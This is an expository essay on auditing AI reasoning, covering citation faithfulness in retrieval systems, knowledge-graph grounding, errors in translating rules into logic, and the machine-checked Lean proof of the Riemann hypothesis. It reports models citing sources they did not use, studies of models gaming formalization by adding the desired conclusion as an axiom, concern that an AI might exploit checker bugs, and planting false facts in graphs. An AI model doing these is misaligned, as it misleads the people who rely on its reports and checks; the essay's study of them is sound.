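Training on a second task requires a second set of answers, and the task must separate the right concepts. The overview gives an example with only two training pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. Adding the question of which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. The overview's claim that sums and products together leave none isn't quite right for these two pairs, because a network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing any sum or product. The sum and product of two numbers determine which numbers they are, but not their order. For the car, the emergency rule is a useful second task, provided developers train on it before anyone drives the vehicle.

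**Uncertainty estimates** are meant to show where ambiguity remains. Hybrid systems are usually very confident even about symbols they have learned wrongly. The bears method trains a group of networks, typically five to ten, and encourages them to satisfy the rule in different ways. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. The rule treats these two alike but treats green lights differently, so the networks agree only about green lights. The averaged system is therefore confident about green lights and unsure about the other two. People can then focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts.

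This needs a system that can represent dependent possibilities. Suppose the task is whether two bits differ, and the true pair is 1 and 0. A system that represents its uncertainty accurately should give 10 and 01 a probability of one half each. If it can only store a separate probability for each bit, it has to give each bit a one-half chance of being 1, which puts a quarter of the probability on 11 and another quarter on 00, both of which give the wrong answer. Many hybrid systems make this simplification to save computing time. Training several networks takes several times as much computation, and agreement between them does not prove that the symbols mean what their labels say, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

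**Pretrained models** offer another way to address this problem. A model trained on millions of captioned photographs already has some ability to recognize a red light, and it didn't learn this from the rule about stopping. Stein and colleagues propose prompting such a model for the symbols and passing them to an ordinary program. In their tests, the best of these systems beat the best trained system by 39 percentage points on family relationships and 15 on pictures of objects, but trailed it by 11 to 31 points on the other three tasks. The gap narrowed as the pretrained models grew, and current models are far stronger than the ones they used. Some of the trained systems' lead also came from wrong symbols that happened to give the right answers.

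This approach saves the cost of labelling and removes the training pressure to distort a symbol's meaning to fit the rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the symbol means what its label says. Marra and colleagues warn that a system may inherit a pretrained model's conceptual errors along with its knowledge, and the overview cites 2025 studies in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. If a developer then trains the model further on final answers alone, the pressure to distort meanings returns.

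An auditor can test for misused symbols with far less effort than a developer needs to prevent them. To check "pedestrian", the auditor could take 300 random scenes that contain a pedestrian and no red light, and compare the network's symbols with the pictures. If all 300 are right, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in such scenes is below about 1 per cent. The choice of scenes matters more than the number, because a sample in which every pedestrian stands near a red light could miss the misuse. The result also holds only for scenes like those in the sample, so a car that moves from Arizona to Norway needs to be tested on a new sample.

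## Whether the answer comes from the source that is shown

An auditor can test a learned symbol by comparing it with the scene in front of the camera. Similarly, an auditor can compare a language model's answer with the page it cites. If they agree, the page supports the answer, but the model may not have used the page, and the page may be wrong.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is. The chatbot finds an encyclopedia article online, answers "Paris" and cites the article. The article supports the answer, but the model learned the tower's location in training and might have answered "Paris" whatever the article contained. If someone changed "Paris" to "Rome" throughout the article and the model still answered "Paris", the cited article would have made no difference to the answer. More generally, an answer can be accurate, supported by the cited source or based on that source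 without being all three.

| Answer and cited page | Does the page support it? | Did the model use the page? | Is the page right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In Paris", from memory, citing an encyclopedia | Yes | No | Yes |
| "324 metres tall", from a guide printed in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Not since 2022 |
| "The world's tallest structure", from a page about the record it held until 1930 | No | Yes | Yes |

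*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. It uses the term *post-rationalisation* for answering from memory and then finding a document that fits.

### How a citation gets into an answer

A typical system splits its documents into passages of about 100 tokens. A search program ranks the passages by how well they match the question, numbers the best few, often five, and puts them into the model's input. The input also includes instructions to answer from these passages and cite them by number. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, predicting citation markers such as "[2]" the same way it predicts the rest of the text.

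Ordinary code controls the search, so a log can record exactly which passages the model received. Code can also reject a citation marker that matches no passage. But this design doesn't force the model to take the words before "[2]" from passage 2.

Some systems separate answering from citing even further. Command R+, the model that Wallat and colleagues tested, first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. Other systems look for sources only after the answer is complete, so those sources can't have influenced it, though they may still be good ones. Yash Saxena, a doctoral student who compared the two approaches, said in *Interview with Yash Saxena* (Smith, 2026) that people judged citations added afterwards to be more accurate than those the model wrote along with its answer.

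Researchers first measured whether a cited source supports the sentence it is attached to, since a person can judge this by reading. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check four search engines that write out their answers, including Bing Chat. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported their sentence, ranging from 63.6 to 89.5 per cent across the engines. Newer systems seem to do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark with rates from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search, although the benchmark used different questions and a different method of judging.

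### Moving a citation with four words

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+ questions that people had typed into Google. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should be unaffected by the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

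The 57 per cent applies to citations in a test designed to mislead the model, though it is sometimes taken as the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The 55 per cent is even harder to interpret, because the model may have kept citing those documents for its original reason.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a control that left out the added phrase. When the documents were ones the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, every control answer cited them again, so a high rate for these documents would not show that the phrase had an effect. Their main test used passages that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited, and for these the control rate was zero. With the phrase added, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of claims on two sets of questions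 based on Wikipedia, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then took the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from this answer and added them to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in its input.

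They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, a reward that doesn't depend on citing the right passage. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points.

These results show that wording affects which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite one that contains the words of its answer.

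van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible explanation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of similar structure. After writing "Kampala", the model could either open a citation or end the sentence. They then copied activations from one run into the other to find out which ones affected this choice.

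One important activation was at the word "Uganda" in the question, although the question was identical in both runs. It probably carried information that the same name had appeared in the document. The activation at the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that matching names can determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs in parallel to the one that produces the answer. They studied only one model in this detail, mostly on questions with a single document and a single fact, but such a process would explain why four copied words can move a citation.

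### Replacing the fact on the page

We can test whether a model used a page by removing the page and asking again, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the page had no influence while it was there. If the model still answers "Paris", another passage or the model's memory may have supplied the answer, as the tourist guide did in the symbolic store.

Replacing the fact is more informative because the source then conflicts with the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had models answer questions from five retrieved passages and picked out a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They changed it to a false number in every passage and asked again. They counted answers with the false number as coming from the passages and answers with the original number as coming from memory. They discarded about a fifth of the cases because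 the answer contained neither number.

Among the versions of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 per cent with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3 per cent with 14 billion. It was 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, at least 89 per cent of these answers still included a citation. In one case, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of those passages.

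The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one.

| Difference between the dates | Qwen2.5 7B: from memory | Qwen2.5 14B: from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a source that says a medieval empire was founded in 1866, so the first row is the best guide to what happens with believable sources. At first, Abbas and colleagues left the titles of the passages unchanged, so a model could sometimes read the true year there. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the rates for the strongest current models may be quite different.

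In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5 14B also gave both the false number and the one it had learned in training, with a warning that the source might be wrong. When the altered passages dated the last season of a television show to 2029, for example, it gave that date but added that it might be an error. The test was not designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages. For an auditor, they are better than either of the expected outcomes because they reveal the conflict.

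Automatic support checkers did little better than guessing at identifying which answers came from the model's memory. The checkers themselves were partly at fault. Abbas and colleagues had removed the true number from every passage in their test, and Qwen2.5 7B gave 35 answers from memory. None of the passages it cited for them contained the number in the answer, so a good checker should have objected to all 35. Abbas and colleagues argue that the failure is inevitable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, where an article on the Eiffel Tower will agree with "Paris" whether or not the model read it, but it can't explain the result of this test.

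They then looked for a way to identify answers from memory without altering the passages. The best signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, but at most 45 per cent of the answers they flagged came from memory. The signals mainly detected whether the model could answer without the passages, and a model that can do so may still take its answer from them. Of 220 answers that Qwen2.5 7B could have given without any passages, 191 changed to the false number when the passages did. So an auditor can't conclude that a model didn't use the article on the Eiffel Tower just because it could have given the tower's location without it. Someone has to change the article and check whether the answer changes.

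### Answering freely from a graph

To retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a system first matches the names in a question to entries in the graph. It then collects facts connected to those entries, usually within a few links, and adds them to the model's input as text. The model can still rely on what it learned in training instead of these facts, just as it can when given documents.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model follows such facts, using 4,028 multiple-choice questions with several versions of the graph for each. One question asks which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. With the intact graph, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose the right answer 60.9 per cent of the time. When they replaced the answer in the graph, for example changing the euro to the French franc, the model chose the replacement only 42.4 per cent of the time. When they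 removed a necessary link, it correctly chose "insufficient information" about 55 per cent of the time, although almost all of these graphs contained an "Unknown entity" label that showed something was missing.

Pham and colleagues then added notes on which facts were relevant to the question. This helped whenever the graph still contained an answer, but accuracy fell to 47.4 per cent when a link was missing. The remaining facts were still relevant, and the notes seem to have made the model more likely to answer from them. An auditor who sees a list of relevant facts beside an answer could make the same mistake, because every listed fact can be relevant even when a fact needed to complete the argument is missing.

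Instructions can make a model rely less on memory. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google facts that belonged to a different question. When the models could also use their own knowledge, their score for correct answers fell from 0.63 to 0.23 out of 1, and almost all of the remaining score came from questions they could answer with no graph. When instructed to use only the facts provided, they scored 0.005 with the wrong facts, so they evidently held back answers they remembered. When the input contains the right facts, however, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model took it from those facts or from memory.

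The stricter instructions also required the models to list the facts they had used. Even with the right graph, about 9 per cent of the listed facts were not in the input. A program can find these by comparing the list with the input, and could then reject the answer or ask for another. This comparison doesn't show whether the facts that do match had any effect on the answer.

### Restricting the model to real paths

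Linhao Luo and colleagues have tried to tie the model's reasoning more closely to the graph. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a model first plans a sequence of relations, such as "capital of" followed by "currency". The system then retrieves the graph paths that fit the plan, and the model reasons from them. Because this last step is unconstrained, the model can still invent paths. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with the token-blocking design that Guo and colleagues describe.

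Their system collects every path within two links of the entries named in the question. It writes each path as text, divides it into tokens and stores the result in a *trie*, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. At every step, a program changes the model's probability for each possible next token:

new probability = model's probability × C

C is 1 if the text so far plus that token matches the start of a stored path, and 0 otherwise. After "Paris, capital of, France, currency", the model can write "euro" if the graph contains that link, but it can't write "dollar".

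Once the path is complete, the model writes a proposed answer. It does this for ten paths, and a second, more general language model reads all ten paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that the restriction applies to neither the proposed answers nor the final answer. The answer therefore does not have to come from the path.

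When Luo and colleagues removed the restriction on the harder of their two main benchmarks, accuracy stayed almost the same, but only 48.1 per cent of the correct answers came with a real path. For example, the unrestricted model gave Tampa as the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell in its path, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the restriction, the path led to Mobile. If a model can answer correctly after writing a false path, a true path beside the same answer isn't good evidence that the model used the path. On the easier benchmark, accuracy fell without the restriction, so the paths probably contributed more there.

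A path that exists in the graph can also fail to support the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the restricted system followed a link from Ferguson to a child and another from the child to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path shows only that the two have a child together. Luo and colleagues present this as an example of faithful reasoning because they measure faithfulness only by whether the path is in the graph.

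A program could enforce the last step by copying the answer from the end of the path, but something still has to choose among the ten paths. When Luo and colleagues dropped the second language model and kept all the proposed answers, the share of correct answers fell from 80 to 58 per cent on the easier benchmark and from 61 to 33 per cent on the harder one. The second model could instead choose a path by number, and a program could then copy that path's endpoint. The model's memory might still influence the choice, but the answer would always come from one of the paths.

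*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes publishing both the usual accuracy score and the share of answers that come from exploring the graph, because a system can score well on accuracy by answering from memory alone.

### Errors in the graph

Luo and colleagues treat a path in the graph as trustworthy because the facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified. That assumption is fair for a graph that many people maintain, but poor for one that a program has built from a company's documents.

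NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, collected statements from web pages. Andrew Carlson and colleagues reported in 2010 that it had gathered about 242,000 in 67 days, and estimated that 74 per cent were correct. The accuracy of new statements fell from about 90 to 57 per cent during the run because the program learned from its earlier conclusions, including the wrong ones.

Language models can now do the extraction, but they leave a lot out. In *KGGen* (2025), Belinda Mo and colleagues built graphs from 100 articles, each with 15 facts that the graph should contain. Their method preserved 66 per cent of the facts, compared with 48 per cent for Microsoft's GraphRAG. These figures measure omissions, and a graph with few omissions can still contain many false statements. Both error rates depend on the documents, so a company would have to measure them on its own graph.

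A record that links each fact to the passage it came from makes false statements much easier to find. Suppose a program reads about the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas and stores 165 metres as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who opens the passage will see the mistake. If a document turns out to be unreliable, an editor can also use the links to find every fact that came from it.

Other errors are harder to catch this way. If the program merges Paris, France, with Paris, Texas, each fact about "Paris" may match its own passage, and someone will notice the mistake only by comparing the two passages. If the passage gives the tower's old height, the wrong answer will match its source. A fact that the program missed has no record to check, which is serious when the fact is an exception, such as a condition under which an insurer doesn't have to pay.

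The model that reads the graph may not detect such errors. Canedo found that models given facts from the wrong question gave no sign of a problem. He also describes earlier work in which deliberately false facts reduced the score of *Reasoning on Graphs* from 70 to 38 per cent. Anyone who can add facts to the graph can therefore change the system's answers without altering the model or its instructions. If every fact must have a supporting passage, an attacker has to plant a document too, which leaves more for an investigator to find.

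### When a supporting source is enough

Many users may not care how the model arrived at "Paris", only whether the tower is there. A reliable article settles that even if the model never read it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source that supports an answer *corroborative* and one that influenced it *contributive*. Magazine fact-checkers need only corroborative sources, because they look for good evidence for each statement, regardless of which source the writer used.

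This reply is right for a single statement that one source can settle. It is even a reason to find sources after the model has answered, since those citations were more accurate in Saxena's evaluation. An auditor of such a system should mostly check whether the sources are reliable and support the answers, and spend much less time on what happened inside the model.

The reply is weaker when the evidence is mixed. Suppose ten studies tested a treatment and three found a benefit. A model can answer from its training that the treatment works, then search for support and cite only those three. Each citation will pass a check that the source supports the claim. But the auditor needs to know what the search returned and whether the other seven studies could have changed the answer, which a list of supporting sources doesn't show.

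It also fails when the source later changes. A hospital's system may cite the current Medicare rule correctly in every answer while the model is reproducing the rule from its training. When the hospital updates its store, the answers may stay the same and cite a page that now contradicts them. The hospital could check for this in advance by changing some payment amounts in a test copy of the store and counting how many answers change to match.

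Decisions about people are the clearest case for requiring that a cited source influenced the answer as well as supports it. A bank that refuses a loan can probably find a clause in its lending policy that fits the refusal. If the model refused because of the applicant's postcode, the applicant has been given the wrong reason, even though the clause is real and supports the decision. An auditor can remove the clause from a test copy of the policy and run the application again, then restore the clause and run it with a different postcode. If only the new postcode changes the decision, the system didn't need the cited clause to refuse the loan.

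## What a machine-checked derivation establishes

The bank could instead have a program apply its lending policy. If the program uses a clause to derive a refusal, that clause did help produce the decision. But people write lending policies and loan applications in ordinary language, so both have to be translated into formal statements first. In recent systems, a language model usually does this.

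Three systems from 2023 use this design. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a language model breaks a question into steps and writes them as code, and an ordinary interpreter runs the code to get the answer. In Logic-LM, the model translates the question for a symbolic solver and can try again using the solver's error messages. In LINC, the model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, which has symbols for words such as "not", "or" and "every", and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. LINC repeats this several times and takes the most common result.

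In all three, the answer follows from the formal text because the reasoning program has no stored knowledge of its own. But a network still writes the formal text, and the derivation doesn't show why the network produced those premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists ways a model can misstate a logic problem, such as inventing a premise or putting a "not" in the wrong place. The most blatant is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. The prover can then validly derive the conclusion in one step.

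### One rule and two verdicts

A translation can also go wrong without any such trick. Suppose an office has the rule "No one may enter without a badge or an escort", and a visitor called Dana arrives with an escort but no badge. A model could translate the rule in two ways:

```
Reading 1:  forbidden(x) ↔ ¬badge(x) ∧ ¬escort(x)
Reading 2:  forbidden(x) ↔ ¬badge(x) ∨ ¬escort(x)
```

The sign ↔ means "exactly when", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Under the first reading, only people who lack both a badge and an escort are forbidden to enter. Dana has an escort, so the solver derives that Dana may enter. Under the second reading, anyone who lacks either one is forbidden to enter. Dana has no badge, so the solver derives that Dana may not enter.

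| Visitor has | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Badge and escort | May enter | May enter |
| Badge only | May enter | Forbidden |
| Escort only | May enter | Forbidden |
| Neither | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both derivations are valid, so an auditor who checked only the logic would accept either one. Most people would probably choose the first reading, but a laboratory that wants every visitor identified and accompanied might put up the same sign.

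The formulas also include an assumption that isn't in the sentence, that anyone the sign doesn't bar may enter. If the model had written "if" instead of "exactly when", the solver could still prove under the second reading that Dana may not enter, but under the first it could prove nothing about Dana.

### How often translations go wrong

Some translation mistakes are easy to detect because the solver can't parse the translation. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) blocked every token that would break the solver's grammar, which cut the share of questions without an answer from 17.8 to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 48.5 to 54.5 per cent, and Chen attributes most of the remaining trouble to translations that the solver could parse but that were wrong. One premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century",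 so the solver couldn't compare them. The models were small and old, and they did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so these results are better evidence of the kinds of mistake than of how common they are now.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the second kind of mistake in mathematics. They collected 227 statements from university textbooks and had language models translate them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and see its error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed. Two language models judged whether each one matched the textbook, and three people reviewed the 67 that failed this check. The reviewers found that 54 differed in meaning from the textbook, so at least 27 per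 cent of the compiled translations were wrong.

According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean's library returns the zero matrix as the inverse of those matrices. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions, although it doesn't contain the identity. The Lean translation is false, yet one of the three reviewers gave it 10 out of 10. The others gave it 5 and 2.

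Error messages increased both the number of translations that the judges accepted and the number that compiled but were rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so rejections rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising until Lean reports no errors can end up with a different theorem. In runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9 per cent of translations that took one or two steps, but 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements also take more steps, so the revisions may not be the only cause, but an auditor could still treat a long run as a warning.

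Newer models do much better. With one attempt at each statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled 94.3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 96.0 per cent. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other models reviewed the rejections more closely and classified only 4 as translation errors. The true error rates are unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. GPT-6 Astra and Opus may also have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus did part of the reviewing.

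As translators improve, the judge's objections become less useful. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of correct translations and misses 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of translations are wrong, 79 per cent of its objections are right. If only 1 per cent are wrong, that falls to 8 per cent. People who keep investigating false alarms may well start to ignore the judge's objections.

### Catching a wrong translation

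One remedy is to translate a sentence into logic several times and have a solver look for a case where the translations disagree. For the office rule, the solver would find a visitor with an escort but no badge. A manager can say, without reading any logic, whether that visitor may enter. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this method to software requirements. It treats persistent disagreement as a sign that a requirement has more than one plausible reading, and uses the solver's cases to help people reword it.

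Amazon's automated reasoning checks also compare translations. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a two-stage method. First, a language model turns a policy document into formal rules, which people can correct. Each rule comes with a plain-language version (*VERAFI*, 2025). Then, when a chatbot answers a question about the policy, a language model translates the question and the answer, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. Where mistakes would be serious, the system makes several translations and checks that they are equivalent.

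An and colleagues report soundness above 99 per cent, meaning that the system almost never marked an invalid answer as valid. A bank or a hospital is right to prioritise avoiding that mistake. But the measure doesn't count valid answers that the system failed to confirm, so a checker that never confirmed anything would have perfect soundness. People can check the policy's rules, but they can't check every translation in the second stage because each new conversation needs its own. If an employee writes "my manager is walking me in", the model has to classify that immediately as an escort or not.

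Repetition works best against random mistakes. If each of three translations has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand cases. But if the sentence causes every model to make the same mistake, the risk stays at one in ten. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that different language models tend to make the same errors.

Comparing translations is also harder in mathematics than in an office policy. A solver can check all four cases of the office rule, but no program can decide whether every pair of mathematical statements is equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, their program proved that 113 were equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70.

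Another remedy is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide the mistake. Both versions of the office rule could translate back to "No one may enter without a badge or an escort", which matches the sign. Translating the rule into cases, such as "A visitor with an escort but no badge may not enter", would be more useful.

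People can also review the formal rules, if they have a description they can trust. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied policies that determine which requests a cloud system allows. It found that language models explained these policies fluently but not precisely enough. The paper's tool computes an exact description of the allowed requests and has a language model simplify it. The tool then measures how well the simpler version matches the policy, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. In a user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The reviewers still needed to know what the policy was meant to allow, which no tool could compute.

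### Seventeen million lines and about twenty to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a checker can do when the translation is not in doubt. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which its value is 0), which control how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through.

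This was possible because Lean separates what a theorem states from how someone proves it. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. If a step claims to derive B from "A" and "if A then B", the kernel confirms that the formulas match. The check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the step, or on whether the proof is roundabout. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof uses.

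In ordinary notation, the statement is:

If ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The excluded negative numbers are known zeros that the hypothesis does not cover. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because of the same feature of Lean that spoiled the theorem about matrices. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, and the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, happens to give about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes how they wrote the definition. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to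 prime numbers.

The axioms matter because someone could cheat by assuming the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the proof's 175,187 files. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that this proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

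The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though he has not seen an agent try this unasked. Several independently written checkers therefore examined the Riemann proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. It checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

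Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, but the checking did not rely only on Claude's work. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and checkers written by other programmers also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have gone undetected only if it exploited a flaw in every checker.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein reports that it proves the same five theorems from the same three axioms, and that six kernels accepted it. A reader still has to inspect about twenty lines plus the library's definitions. But the two versions use different editions of the library, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally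 checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

### When the statement itself is long or wrong

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is shorter and better studied than almost any other, but it can still be written incorrectly in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Someone might write the theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false even though it compiles.

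A mistake that makes the statement false would soon come to light, because the kernel would accept no proof of it. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because an AI can prove the weakened theorem honestly and every checker will accept the result. Some of the wrong translations that Zhang and colleagues found were tautologies, and others had conditions that nothing could meet, so proving them would establish nothing.

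The post also examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of the 290 papers that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only one of the paper's corollaries.

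Definitions can be harder to check than the statement that uses them. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This argument is reasonable, but it provides less certainty than people usually expect from a proof checker.

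### Knowing that a theorem holds and knowing why

People can hardly follow the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though the record of its steps is complete. Such a record was supposed to let a person follow the reasoning. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

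Others have begun to reconstruct it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* outlines three stages. The proof first finds an upper bound for certain sums over prime numbers. It then shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would push those sums past the bound. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out the corresponding zeros with a real part below 1/2. Most of the difficulty lies in the first stage. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces that stage to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

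The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their argument concerns what mathematicians should want from a proof and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Someone who only wants to use the result can do without the insight. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is always right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, and Alpöge's release proves that form too, so a programmer can now rely on the test without reading the proof. A mathematician who wants to know whether the same method would work for other functions still needs to understand the proof.

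The same difference matters in an audit. Suppose a solver refuses a loan with a valid derivation of ten thousand steps. The bank can be certain that the refusal follows from its formal rules, but the applicant won't learn what to do about it. The bank can also use the solver to find the smallest change to the application that would lead to approval, which it can't do with a finished proof alone. Learning that their income would have to be £2,000 higher is far more useful to the applicant than the derivation.

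### Where there is something to check against

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone wrote it in Lean. With software, someone usually has to write the specification first. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

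Programs usually need translating as well. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), AI agents translate both a program and its documentation into a language a verifier can process. The paper doesn't call the result end-to-end verification, because no formal proof covers every translation. Amazon takes a different approach with Cedar, its language for access policies. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to check that they agree. The proof covers only the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

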